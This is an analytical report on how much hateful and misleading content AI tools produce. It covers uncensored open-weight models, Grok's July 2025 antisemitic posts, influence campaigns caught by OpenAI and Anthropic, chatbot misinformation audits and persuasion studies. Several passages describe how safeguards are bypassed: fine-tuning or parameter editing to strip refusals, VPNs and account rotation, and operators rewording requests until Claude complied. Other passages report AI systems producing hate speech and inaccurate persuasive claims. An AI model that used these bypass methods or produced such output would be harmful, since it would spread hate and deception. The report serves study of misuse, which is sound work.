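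JTA's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* (2025) reports that ADL also tested 17 open-weight models and found them easy to manipulate into producing antisemitic content, though its prompts were long and elaborate. Someone who wants hateful text from an open-weight model can avoid writing such prompts by downloading a version that somebody has already altered.

As with image models, fine-tuning can undo the training to refuse, in this case with examples that contain no refusals. Another method is to edit the parameters directly to suppress the internal pattern that leads to a refusal. Neither method takes much computing power. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites earlier research in which about an hour of fine-tuning on a consumer graphics card made a model comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused.

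Fine-tuning can also teach a model to imitate a hateful community. In 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher trained an open-weight model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board. Bots running the resulting model, GPT-4chan, then made about 30,000 posts on the board in a few days. Some users grew suspicious, largely because so many posts came from one location. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, blocked further downloads.

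Most of today's altered models have broader uses. Several groups have counted them on Hugging Face, and their totals depend on how they define an altered model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes ordinary models that never had strong refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) separates newly altered models from repackaged copies. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (NPR, via WYSU, 2026) gives the number of models altered by direct editing.

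| | Date | Models | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | August 2025 | 11,598 | Any text model without proper content filtering, including copies |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Models described with words such as "uncensored" or "role-play" |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471, plus 8,164 copies | Models whose makers deliberately removed refusals |
| WYSU | May 2026 | More than 6,000 | Models altered by direct editing |

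The counts overlap, so they can't be added together. An AI classifier made 10a Labs' count, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

10a Labs found that people published about 89 newly altered models a month before a tool that automates the work appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Much of the supply depends on a few accounts, as it does with the copies of Civitai's image models. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, which are smaller files that run on ordinary computers.

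Download totals are harder to interpret. The models Sokhansanj found had 43.1 million downloads, but one person can download the same file many times. Lin and colleagues' average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total. Ten models account for nearly half of that, and most are general-purpose models that refused few or no requests when their developers released them. Many people who downloaded them probably had no interest in prohibited content.

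The alterations make models more likely to comply with unsafe requests. In Sokhansanj's test, altered models complied with 80.0% of such requests, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Lin and colleagues used different prompts and counted a reply as compliant if it contained no standard refusal phrase. Models they classed as uncensored complied with 53% of requests involving hate, insults or violence, and other models with 19%. The rates for all harmful requests were 69% and 23%, so even uncensored models refused hateful or violent requests more often than harmful requests overall.

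Few makers advertise these models for hateful content. Lin and colleagues found 238 labelled for hateful or insulting speech, about 2% of the total, compared with 3,446 for erotic role-play. Wang and colleagues found only one of 23,947 image models advertised for hate, harassment or extremism. Both counts cover only the uses that makers choose to advertise.

Paid services also seem to concentrate on things other than hateful material. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 malicious services built on language models. The operators either misused access to mainstream models or ran uncensored ones, and they sold help with malware, phishing emails and scam websites. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found using uncensored models, 37% were general chatbots. 10a Labs classed 25% of the 1,643 as explicitly malicious, for reasons such as hacking and fraud. Someone who only wants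 a hateful leaflet has little reason to pay, because a free model can write it.

#### Legitimate reasons for wanting them

People also have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. Security researchers need to study attacks, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot, according to WYSU. Anyone who trains a classifier to detect hate speech needs examples of it, and a novelist may need a convincing racist character. Lin and colleagues found 390 models labelled for medical advice and anatomy, where ordinary models sometimes refuse harmless questions.

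The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". The same worry is a reason to release open models, but removing a model's refusals removes the sensible ones along with the overcautious ones. A moderator who needs sample insults may end up with a model that will also encourage someone to build a bomb.

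Nobody can say how the legitimate and harmful uses of uncensored models compare, because the models run on private computers and the evidence of use is anecdotal. For example, a member of a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used one to research explosives.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

A provider can also weaken its own guardrails. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, sometimes without being asked for such content. xAI apologised and blamed an update from the previous night, which had added outdated instructions to the text that guides Grok's replies. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

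xAI traced the problem to a few lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. When a user's post was hateful, Grok therefore tended to continue in the same vein.

Elon Musk emphasized instead that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Some users did provoke Grok, but it was following its provider's instructions, so this was not a jailbreak.

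xAI's explanation may also be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the company had changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That was a deliberate change and had nothing to do with old code. In May, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that the country's courts have called imagined, in answers about baseball and taxes. xAI said someone had changed its instructions without authorisation.

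### How much AI-made hate circulates

Some AI-made hateful posts have reached large audiences. Chu and colleagues cite TikTok posts that used apes to demean Black people and had between 820,000 and 3.9 million views each. In August 2026 a congressional candidate in Florida released an AI-made advertisement with antisemitic imagery against a Jewish incumbent. It had more than 1.4 million views, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Antisemitic Campaign Ad Sparks Outrage in Florida Congressional Race* (2026). Politicians of both parties condemned it, so some of those views probably came from people curious about the outrage. Widely viewed examples also can't show how common such posts are.

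Two small samples come closer to measuring how much hateful material circulates. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) classed about 20 of 66 AI-generated images from 4chan and Twitter (30%) as offensive or ideologically charged. Chu and colleagues collected 792 images from 4chan's politics board in the first half of March 2026, without filtering by keyword, and two reviewers agreed that 35 (4.4%) showed a clearly hateful scene. The researchers left out images whose message was mainly in the text, so the full share of hateful images was probably higher. They also did not establish which of the 35 were AI-made.

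None of these figures measures how common AI-made hate is on any platform. That would require a random sample of posts and two difficult judgements about each one, whether it is hateful and whether AI made it. Small error rates can greatly distort estimates of rare content. Suppose one post in 1,000 is AI-made hate, and a detector finds all of it but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would flag about 11 posts in every 1,000, ten of them wrongly, so the estimate would be 11 times too high. Researchers would have to check the flagged posts by hand, as Fontana and colleagues did with Grok's sexualised images.

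Even an accurate count of AI-generated hateful material would not show how much AI has added to the total, because people drew and copied racist caricatures long before image generators existed, and anyone can still repost an old one for free. A generator is more useful to someone who wants new material, such as a video about that morning's news.

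## How much AI-made misinformation is there, and which tools produce it?

About 15% of the articles that European fact-checkers published in June 2026 were about AI-made content, and a similar share of the images and videos that X users had flagged as misleading by January were AI-made. Someone can usually get a fake video of that morning's news with a request that breaks no rule, because the deception lies in how they present the video.

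If the deception lies in how people use the content, people who make misinformation should need jailbreaks and purpose-built tools less than people who make sexual images of real people. Two earlier findings fit this. Most of the misuse that Marchal and colleagues found in news reports exploited a system's normal functions. Wang and colleagues counted 23,947 image models, of which the makers advertised only 20 for political misinformation.

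### Tests with known falsehoods

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether AI products repeat or illustrate false claims that are already spreading. It also sells data about such claims to technology companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

*OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) describes how NewsGuard tested the Sora 2 video generator on 20 false claims, five of which came from Russian disinformation operations. Sora made a realistic video for 16 of them (80%). OpenAI's filters for its later image generator blocked 89% of sexual prompts. The tests used different products and prompts, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the guardrails against false scenes are much looser than those against sexual content.

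NewsGuard has tested chatbots more often. It prompts them about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request to write something that promotes it. The first two test accuracy and only the third tests whether a chatbot will help someone deceive others, but NewsGuard's overall rates combine all three.

| Audit | Size | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer |
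|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 10 chatbots, 19 claims, 570 prompts | About a third | Not given |
| August 2024 | 10 chatbots | 18% | 31% |
| August 2025 | 10 chatbots | 35% | 0% |
| January 2026 | 11 chatbots, 10 claims | More than 28% | Not given |

The first row comes from *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) and covers only claims from a network of fake local news sites. The last row comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard repeated the test in May 2026 but gives the results only to people who register for them.

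The best-known result is in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which found that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*. They also corrected false claims more often, 65% of the time compared with 51% a year earlier. Among the prompts they did answer, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%, which is far less than a doubling.

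Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had updated the chatbots to answer more questions and to search the web. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions, but a chatbot that searches the web can also find a propaganda site and repeat its claims.

The rankings of individual chatbots are based on very few answers. In August 2025, Claude had an error rate of 10% and Gemini 16.67%, according to The Decoder. With 30 prompts per chatbot, that is three wrong answers for Claude and five for Gemini.

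Results also vary by language. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. These rates include refusals, however, and by the same measure English-language chatbots failed 49% of the time in August 2024.

### Why these rates don't describe ordinary use

NewsGuard chooses claims because they are false and spreading, but most people ask chatbots about recipes, homework and spreadsheets. If one question in 1,000 concerned such a claim, and a chatbot repeated the claim 28% of the time, about one answer in 3,600 would repeat a false claim. The real proportion of such questions is unknown, and it probably rises sharply during a war or an election.

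Ten claims are also a small sample, even with three prompts for each, because a chatbot that has found a bad source for a claim is likely to fail all three. NewsGuard picks new claims for each audit, so the apparent improvement in the rate from 35% to 28% could be due to easier claims.

Two tests from August 2026 show how much chatbots' results depend on the claims tested. NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The same week, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published a test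 in which several chatbots repeated false claims about wars, royal quarrels and AI-made images, some even after Full Fact had published a correction.

Chatbots can also mislead people by telling them that fakes are real. NewsGuard showed three chatbots videos it had made from 20 false claims using Sora, a video generator from OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, Grok failed to identify 95% of the videos as AI-made, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%.

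### Campaigns that providers have caught

Reports from AI providers show how some propagandists use the products. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned.

The first group, in Russia, controlled a supposed research platform in Latin America called the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did not know who they worked for. The group mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of its work seemed designed to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. It used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of its false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

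The second group, in Iran, invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost two million Facebook followers. The group also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

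OpenAI and Anthropic rate such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category 6. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine campaigns that used its Claude models, including the three in the table.

| Campaign | Provider | What it did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Research Center | OpenAI | Ran a false research platform and faked documents | Category 5 |
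| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Broadcast pro-Russian stories daily | Category 4 |
| French advertising agency | Anthropic | Published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Category 2 |
| Turkish technology company | Anthropic | Ran about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysia | Category 2 |
| "Tech and Tariffs", linked to China | OpenAI | Spread false claims about ChatGPT user data | Category 1 |

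The Social Research Center was the first Category 5 campaign that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet AI seems to have produced only a small part of what the center published. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and human employees did much of the research. By contrast, the French agency published thousands of AI-written articles in about 20 languages but attracted hardly any readers. OpenAI says the two campaigns in its October report "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

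In these cases the content lacked readers, and AI does little to attract them. Anthropic found that material reached the largest real audiences when state media distributed it, for example by radio or television. In one of its cases, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write articles that other Russian outlets then published.

View counts can also make a campaign look more successful than it was. A Russian campaign called "Stop News" posted 50 videos on YouTube, many with an AI newsreader. They got about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them. The campaign's main X account had 172 followers. Another Russian campaign, which promoted a supposed expert group called the International Burke Institute, got few views on individual posts but had Telegram channels with 10,000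 to 20,000 followers each, according to Fortune (2026).

In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google reported that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of Gemini use by the influence campaigns it had identified. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake content in July 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Some of that increase may come from Microsoft searching more thoroughly.

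### Did the campaigns have to get past guardrails?

Much of what these campaigns requested was ordinary office work, such as translation, editing, job descriptions and pitches to editors. They most often evaded the guardrails that restrict who can use the product. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators used virtual private networks (VPNs) to hide their location. Some of Anthropic's users also rotated accounts or registered with foreign phone numbers.

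Claude did refuse some requests. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified a fabricated dossier as material for political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued. A user working for Russian state media told Claude to remove its warnings that some claims were unverified and to present those claims as confirmed.

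Circumvention therefore matters most when the harm is visible in the request, as with a false accusation against a named person. The operators got past these refusals by rewording their requests, which took persistence but little technical skill. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they aren't evidence of how often people give up after a refusal.

Purpose-built tools do appear in these cases, but they are software built around an unaltered model. The Turkish company used Claude to build a platform that managed fake accounts, made them look established before use and sorted voters by constituency, and it sold access to this platform. The French agency had a program that sent Claude requests in a fixed format and received articles ready to publish. Unlike a nudification service, which supplies a model that will make the prohibited picture, these companies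 supplied everything a propagandist needs except the model.

### What the providers cannot see

Each provider sees only its own users, so its reports can't show which tools propagandists prefer. In the Burke Institute campaign, OpenAI could tell that ChatGPT had written the social media comments and that its models had not written the articles on the institute's website. The operators had copied many of those articles from real academic work. Anthropic can no longer observe a campaign directly once its content is live, and has to rely on public sources and other companies.

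A campaign that runs an open-weight model on its own computers never appears in these reports unless it also uses a hosted product. At least one large campaign has run a model this way. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news sites, was using altered versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 that did not refuse requests. The network is linked to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow. NewsGuard took the claims for its June 2024 audit from his sites.

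CopyCop is an exception to the general pattern because its operators chose altered models. A campaign that publishes on hundreds of sites saves money by running its own model, and no provider can suspend its account, so the operators' choice doesn't necessarily mean that mainstream models had refused their requests.

### AI's share of fact-checks

Fact-checkers see content from every kind of tool. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) collects figures from several dozen fact-checking organisations. The table's October figures come from EDMO (2025), and those for November, December, February and June come from its later reports.

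| Month | Fact-checking articles | About AI-made or AI-altered content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |

Apart from December, the number of articles about AI hardly changed, although EDMO called their share of all articles a new record in October, November and December. There were 210 in October and 211 in February, so the share rose from 12% to 17% only because the number of other articles fell. EDMO's reported changes also imply shares of about 20% for January and 11% for May, which suggests large swings rather than a steady climb.

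The share depends on what fact-checkers choose to examine and how much they have the capacity to check. It also covers more than political deception. EDMO thinks the rise in June probably came from a craze for AI-made videos of football fans at the World Cup, many of them sexualised. The February examples were more political and included a fake video of "immigrant schoolchildren" harassing a teacher in France. In September, AI-made content featured in two of the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026). One concerned floods in Nepal and Tibet, and the other claimed to show Ukrainians being taken to the front by force.

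Britain's share looks higher. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was a confirmed or suspected factor in 24% of Full Fact's fact-checks between January 2025 and March 2026. Of the 112 cases studied closely, the fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in 33 and almost certain in another 13. If those proportions hold for the whole 24%, AI was certainly involved in about 7% of all fact-checks, and certainly or almost certainly in about 10%. The true share is probably between 10% and 24%, because many of the other suspected cases will have been AI-made too.

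Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also judged that 66 of the 112 cases had little or no potential to cause specific harm, 24 of them because too few people believed the claim. The other 46 included scams, false health advice and claims that could contribute to unrest. Politics was the most common subject, and a typical fake showed a prominent politician announcing a policy that did not exist.

### Flagged images and videos on X

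The largest count comes from Community Notes, the system through which X users add corrections to misleading posts. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected about 152,000 pairs of posts and notes about an image or video, with notes written between January 2021 and January 2026, and sorted the pairs using keywords and an AI model.

| | Images (66,135) | Videos (86,131) |
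|---|---|---|
| Real but presented in a misleading way | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

When the researchers checked 600 pairs by hand, they agreed with the "AI-generated" label for 91% of images and 87% of videos. The reported share of AI-made content covers the whole period, most of which came before good video generators existed, so the current share is probably higher. The number of notes about AI-made content rose steadily and jumped after the release of popular tools such as Sora 2.

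AI-made content was also over-represented among the most popular posts. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. For images, AI's share of viral posts averaged 1.56 times its share of all posts in the data; for videos, the ratio was 1.25. Applied to the overall shares, these ratios would mean that AI made about a quarter of the viral misleading images and 16% of the viral misleading videos. People liked these posts more than they discussed them, so some of the popularity may come from users who enjoyed a striking picture without caring whether it was real.

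The data include only posts that somebody wrote a note about and that were still online when the researchers looked, so a fake that fooled everybody would be missing. The median time to a first note was 11.3 hours for AI-made videos and 9.1 hours for real videos presented misleadingly, which may mean that people took longer to recognise the AI-made ones.

The notes give some idea of which tools people use, but a note that mentions a tool doesn't always mean the tool made the content. Among notes on images that named an AI system, 46.8% mentioned Grok, but many of those linked to an answer in which Grok had analysed the post, so Grok was often the source of the correction. For videos, 37.2% mentioned Sora, which is more likely to mean that Sora made them. The systems mentioned most often were all mainstream products.

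These counts provide little information about text. An AI-written comment looks like any other, without the visible flaws that fake photographs often have. Detecting AI use in text would not be enough to identify misinformation, because honest writers use AI too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found signs of AI in 3.4% of opinion articles at three leading newspapers in 2025, up from 0.1% in 2022.

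### Wars and elections

Wars create a sudden demand for pictures that few people can take. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the BBC's fact-checkers found that the three most viewed fake videos had more than 100 million views in total. This figure covers only the most successful examples, so it can't show what share of the war footage people saw was fake.

In the best-known study of AI misinformation in elections, published in 2024, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes that *WIRED* had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some politicians, for example, had openly used AI to translate a speech. They estimated that content similar to the other 39 would usually have been cheap to make without AI, for example by hiring an impersonator, editing a clip or putting a false caption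 on an old one. They concluded that political misinformation stems more from demand for it than from AI.

Later evidence supports much of this. Real footage presented misleadingly still outnumbers AI-made video on X by about six to one, and the campaign that OpenAI rated highest relied largely on people. But the argument about cost has weakened for video. In 2024, faking a convincing clip of a riot or a missile strike without suitable old footage took money and skill. By late 2025, anyone could make one by typing a sentence or two into an app, and flagged videos increased after each new release, which suggests that people did so.

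The 78 cases were also a collection of known examples, so they could not show how common election deepfakes were. The same is true of the cases reported from the US midterms of November 2026. The antisemitic advertisement in Florida, for example, was easy to find because a candidate released it openly. A fake that spreads in private chat groups in the last days before a vote may never reach a fact-checker.

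## How believable and persuasive is the output?

Viewers have to judge a fake video for themselves if it never reaches a fact-checker. In recent experiments, people correctly distinguished AI-made videos from real ones only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But people who mistake an AI-made video for a real one may still doubt its claims, and even if they believe them, they may not change their vote.

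Whether people recognise AI content is a poor guide to how much harm it does. A reader can know that a chatbot wrote an argument and still find it convincing, and a fake nude can harm the woman it depicts even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

### Can people tell that AI made it?

People mostly could not tell older deepfakes from real content. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Its preprint, *As good as chance*, puts overall accuracy at 55.5%, with an uncertainty range of 48.9% to 62.1%. That range includes 50%, so people may have done no better than guessing. Accuracy was 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. It was 62% for audio, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 38% to 83%.

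Accuracy rose to 65% when participants had support such as feedback on their answers or help from AI. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found similar accuracy, 62%, in experiments that tried to improve people's detection of fake faces. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, found that such efforts had mixed results.

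Videos from current AI generators are still hard to spot. For *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent videos of everyday scenes. Half were real, and the rest came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the videos correctly. On average, they predicted their own scores almost exactly but overestimated how they ranked against other people by about 13 percentile points.

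Overconfident participants were more likely to call videos real and to say they would share them. This is a correlation, and it concerns what people said they would do with harmless clips, but it suggests that the people most likely to share a fake may not be the ones who question whether it is real.

How a video is made also affects how believable it is. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips to 87 people, who got 60% right. They recognised 79% of the clips animated by AI from a still picture as AI-made, but only 43% of those Veo 3 made from a written description. There were only six clips per method, so one or two unusually good fakes could have shifted these figures a lot. The researchers also picked the best of several attempts, as a person making a fake presumably would.

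Two experiments on detecting AI-generated portraits gave very different results. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants were right 54% of the time and needed more than ten seconds per picture to do meaningfully better than chance. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people judged 20 portraits each and averaged 85.2% accuracy. Experience with AI is unlikely to explain the gap, because the first study's participants probably included many people who knew the technology well.

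The choice of pictures is a more likely reason. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports accuracy of 80% for pictures from ChatGPT and 89% for those from Google's Imagen 3, in what appears to be the same experiment. A different generator, or a more careful selection of its output, could lower the score much further. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, cites research in which people did much worse on images from more advanced models.

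Cloned voices are convincing too. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone for the real person's voice in about 80% of cases, and recognised cloned voices as artificial in only about 60%. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that clones do not sound more human than real recordings, although earlier researchers had reported such an effect for AI-made faces.

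People probably do worse outside these experiments, where nobody has told them to look for fakes and they may glance at a picture for only a second or two. Software can help with only some material. In research at the University of Florida (2026), programs identified up to 97% of fake faces in still pictures, while people did no better than chance. With videos, the programs' accuracy fell to chance and people did better.

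### How realistic are harmful images?

Most detection experiments use harmless scenes, partly because showing abusive ones to volunteers raises ethical problems. An exception is *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, by Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (October 2026). They generated images with five open models, without external safety filters. Eight people rated 1,500 of the images for realism and several kinds of harm, with at least four people rating each image.

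FLUX.1-dev produced the most realistic harmful images. Of the images from this model that raters judged harmful, 30.9% looked clearly realistic to them, compared with 1.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The study's harm rates imply that at most about a quarter of all FLUX.1-dev images were both harmful and clearly realistic, even though five sixths of the images came from prompts written to produce harmful content.

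The raters knew that AI had made every image, so they were judging quality, and the 30.9% does not measure how many images would fool someone. They also had to mark down implausible scenes, however well drawn. The researchers had turned ordinary news captions into extreme scenes, so this rule may explain part of the difference between FLUX.1-dev's harmful images and its safe ones, 63.3% of which looked clearly realistic.

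All eight raters had a Greek cultural background. This matters most for stereotypes and hate speech, but the raters agreed even less about realism.

### Do people believe the claims?

People can fail to notice that AI wrote a text and still recognise that the text is false. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) gave 697 people a selection from 220 tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Twitter users had written half of the 220 tweets, and GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, had written the rest. Participants had to decide whether each tweet was true and whether a person or AI had written it.

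Participants could tell whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet only 50% of the time, no better than chance. They were better at spotting falsehoods, correctly identifying 92% of the false tweets by people and 89% of those by GPT-3. GPT-3's false tweets therefore deceived them slightly more often, though the researchers call the difference small. GPT-3 had a larger advantage with accurate information, as participants recognised 84% of its true tweets as true, compared with 72% of those by people.

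Many of these falsehoods were familiar, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, so participants could rely on what they already knew. The low rate of deception may not apply to fake news footage of, for example, an explosion that supposedly happened an hour ago. Viewers have no prior knowledge of such an event, and the picture is often their only evidence.

### Does AI-written propaganda change minds?

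For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six articles from covert campaigns, most likely run by Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics. Each participant read about two of the topics and, for comparison, gave their opinion on the other four without reading anything.

| What participants had read | Agreed with the article's main claim |
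|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Any GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended point | 45.6% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles per topic, from improved prompts | 52.7% |

On its own, GPT-3 was almost as persuasive as the propagandists, and with a little editing it was more persuasive. However, the researchers measured agreement immediately and then told participants that the articles were propaganda, so the experiment can't show how long the effect would have lasted.

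*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments on conversations with newer models. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

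A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. One month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or roughly three to four points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most effective model, instructions and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Part of that gap is expected, because people who already agree have less room to move.

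Similar effects appeared during real elections. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, describes experiments in which chatbots shifted participants by about 10 points during the 2025 Canadian and Polish campaigns. The conversations were arranged for the experiments, so the results do not show that chatbots changed the outcome of either election.

### Why the more persuasive models were often less accurate

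Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with factual claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and much better than tailoring the argument to the individual, which added less than half a point on average.

The claims were mostly accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The first row of the table compares the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The other rows cover open models that the researchers trained themselves.

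| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing the reply that another model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

The instruction to use facts had the same drawback. Under this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The model also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and it may have run out of accurate ones that supported its side.

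This doesn't mean that lying is more persuasive than telling the truth. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of false claims rose slightly but it became no more persuasive. False claims also didn't add to persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims.

In the most persuasive combination, the model made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, so each person received nearly seven inaccurate claims. Across all combinations, the model averaged 5.6 claims per conversation and 16% were inaccurate, or about one.

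The researchers made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by using a second model to choose its replies. Anyone who can do the same can avoid providers' moderation altogether.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied stories from other sites and changed little more than the name of the source. After that, they had an OpenAI model rewrite stories with a political slant. Some published articles still contained the model's notes about the tone it had been told to adopt.

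The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and its range of topics widened. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

The researchers showed articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the site began using AI and ten from after, to 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The AI-written articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible. The operators may have changed other things when they adopted AI, so AI may not account for all of the extra output.

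The comparison also shows only that the model matched what the site had previously copied, much of it from the Russian state outlet RT and a partisan American site. Most of the articles seem to have served as background for a few invented stories. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. AI may have contributed mainly by making the site look like a working newspaper.

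### Does cheaper misinformation find more believers?

In 2023 the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, partly because demand for misinformation is limited. They said it was already plentiful and cheap to produce, and that a small minority of people consume most of it. Those people seek it out because it suits their politics or their distrust of institutions, and they already have more than they can read. Most other people get their news from mainstream outlets, so additional falsehoods rarely reach them.

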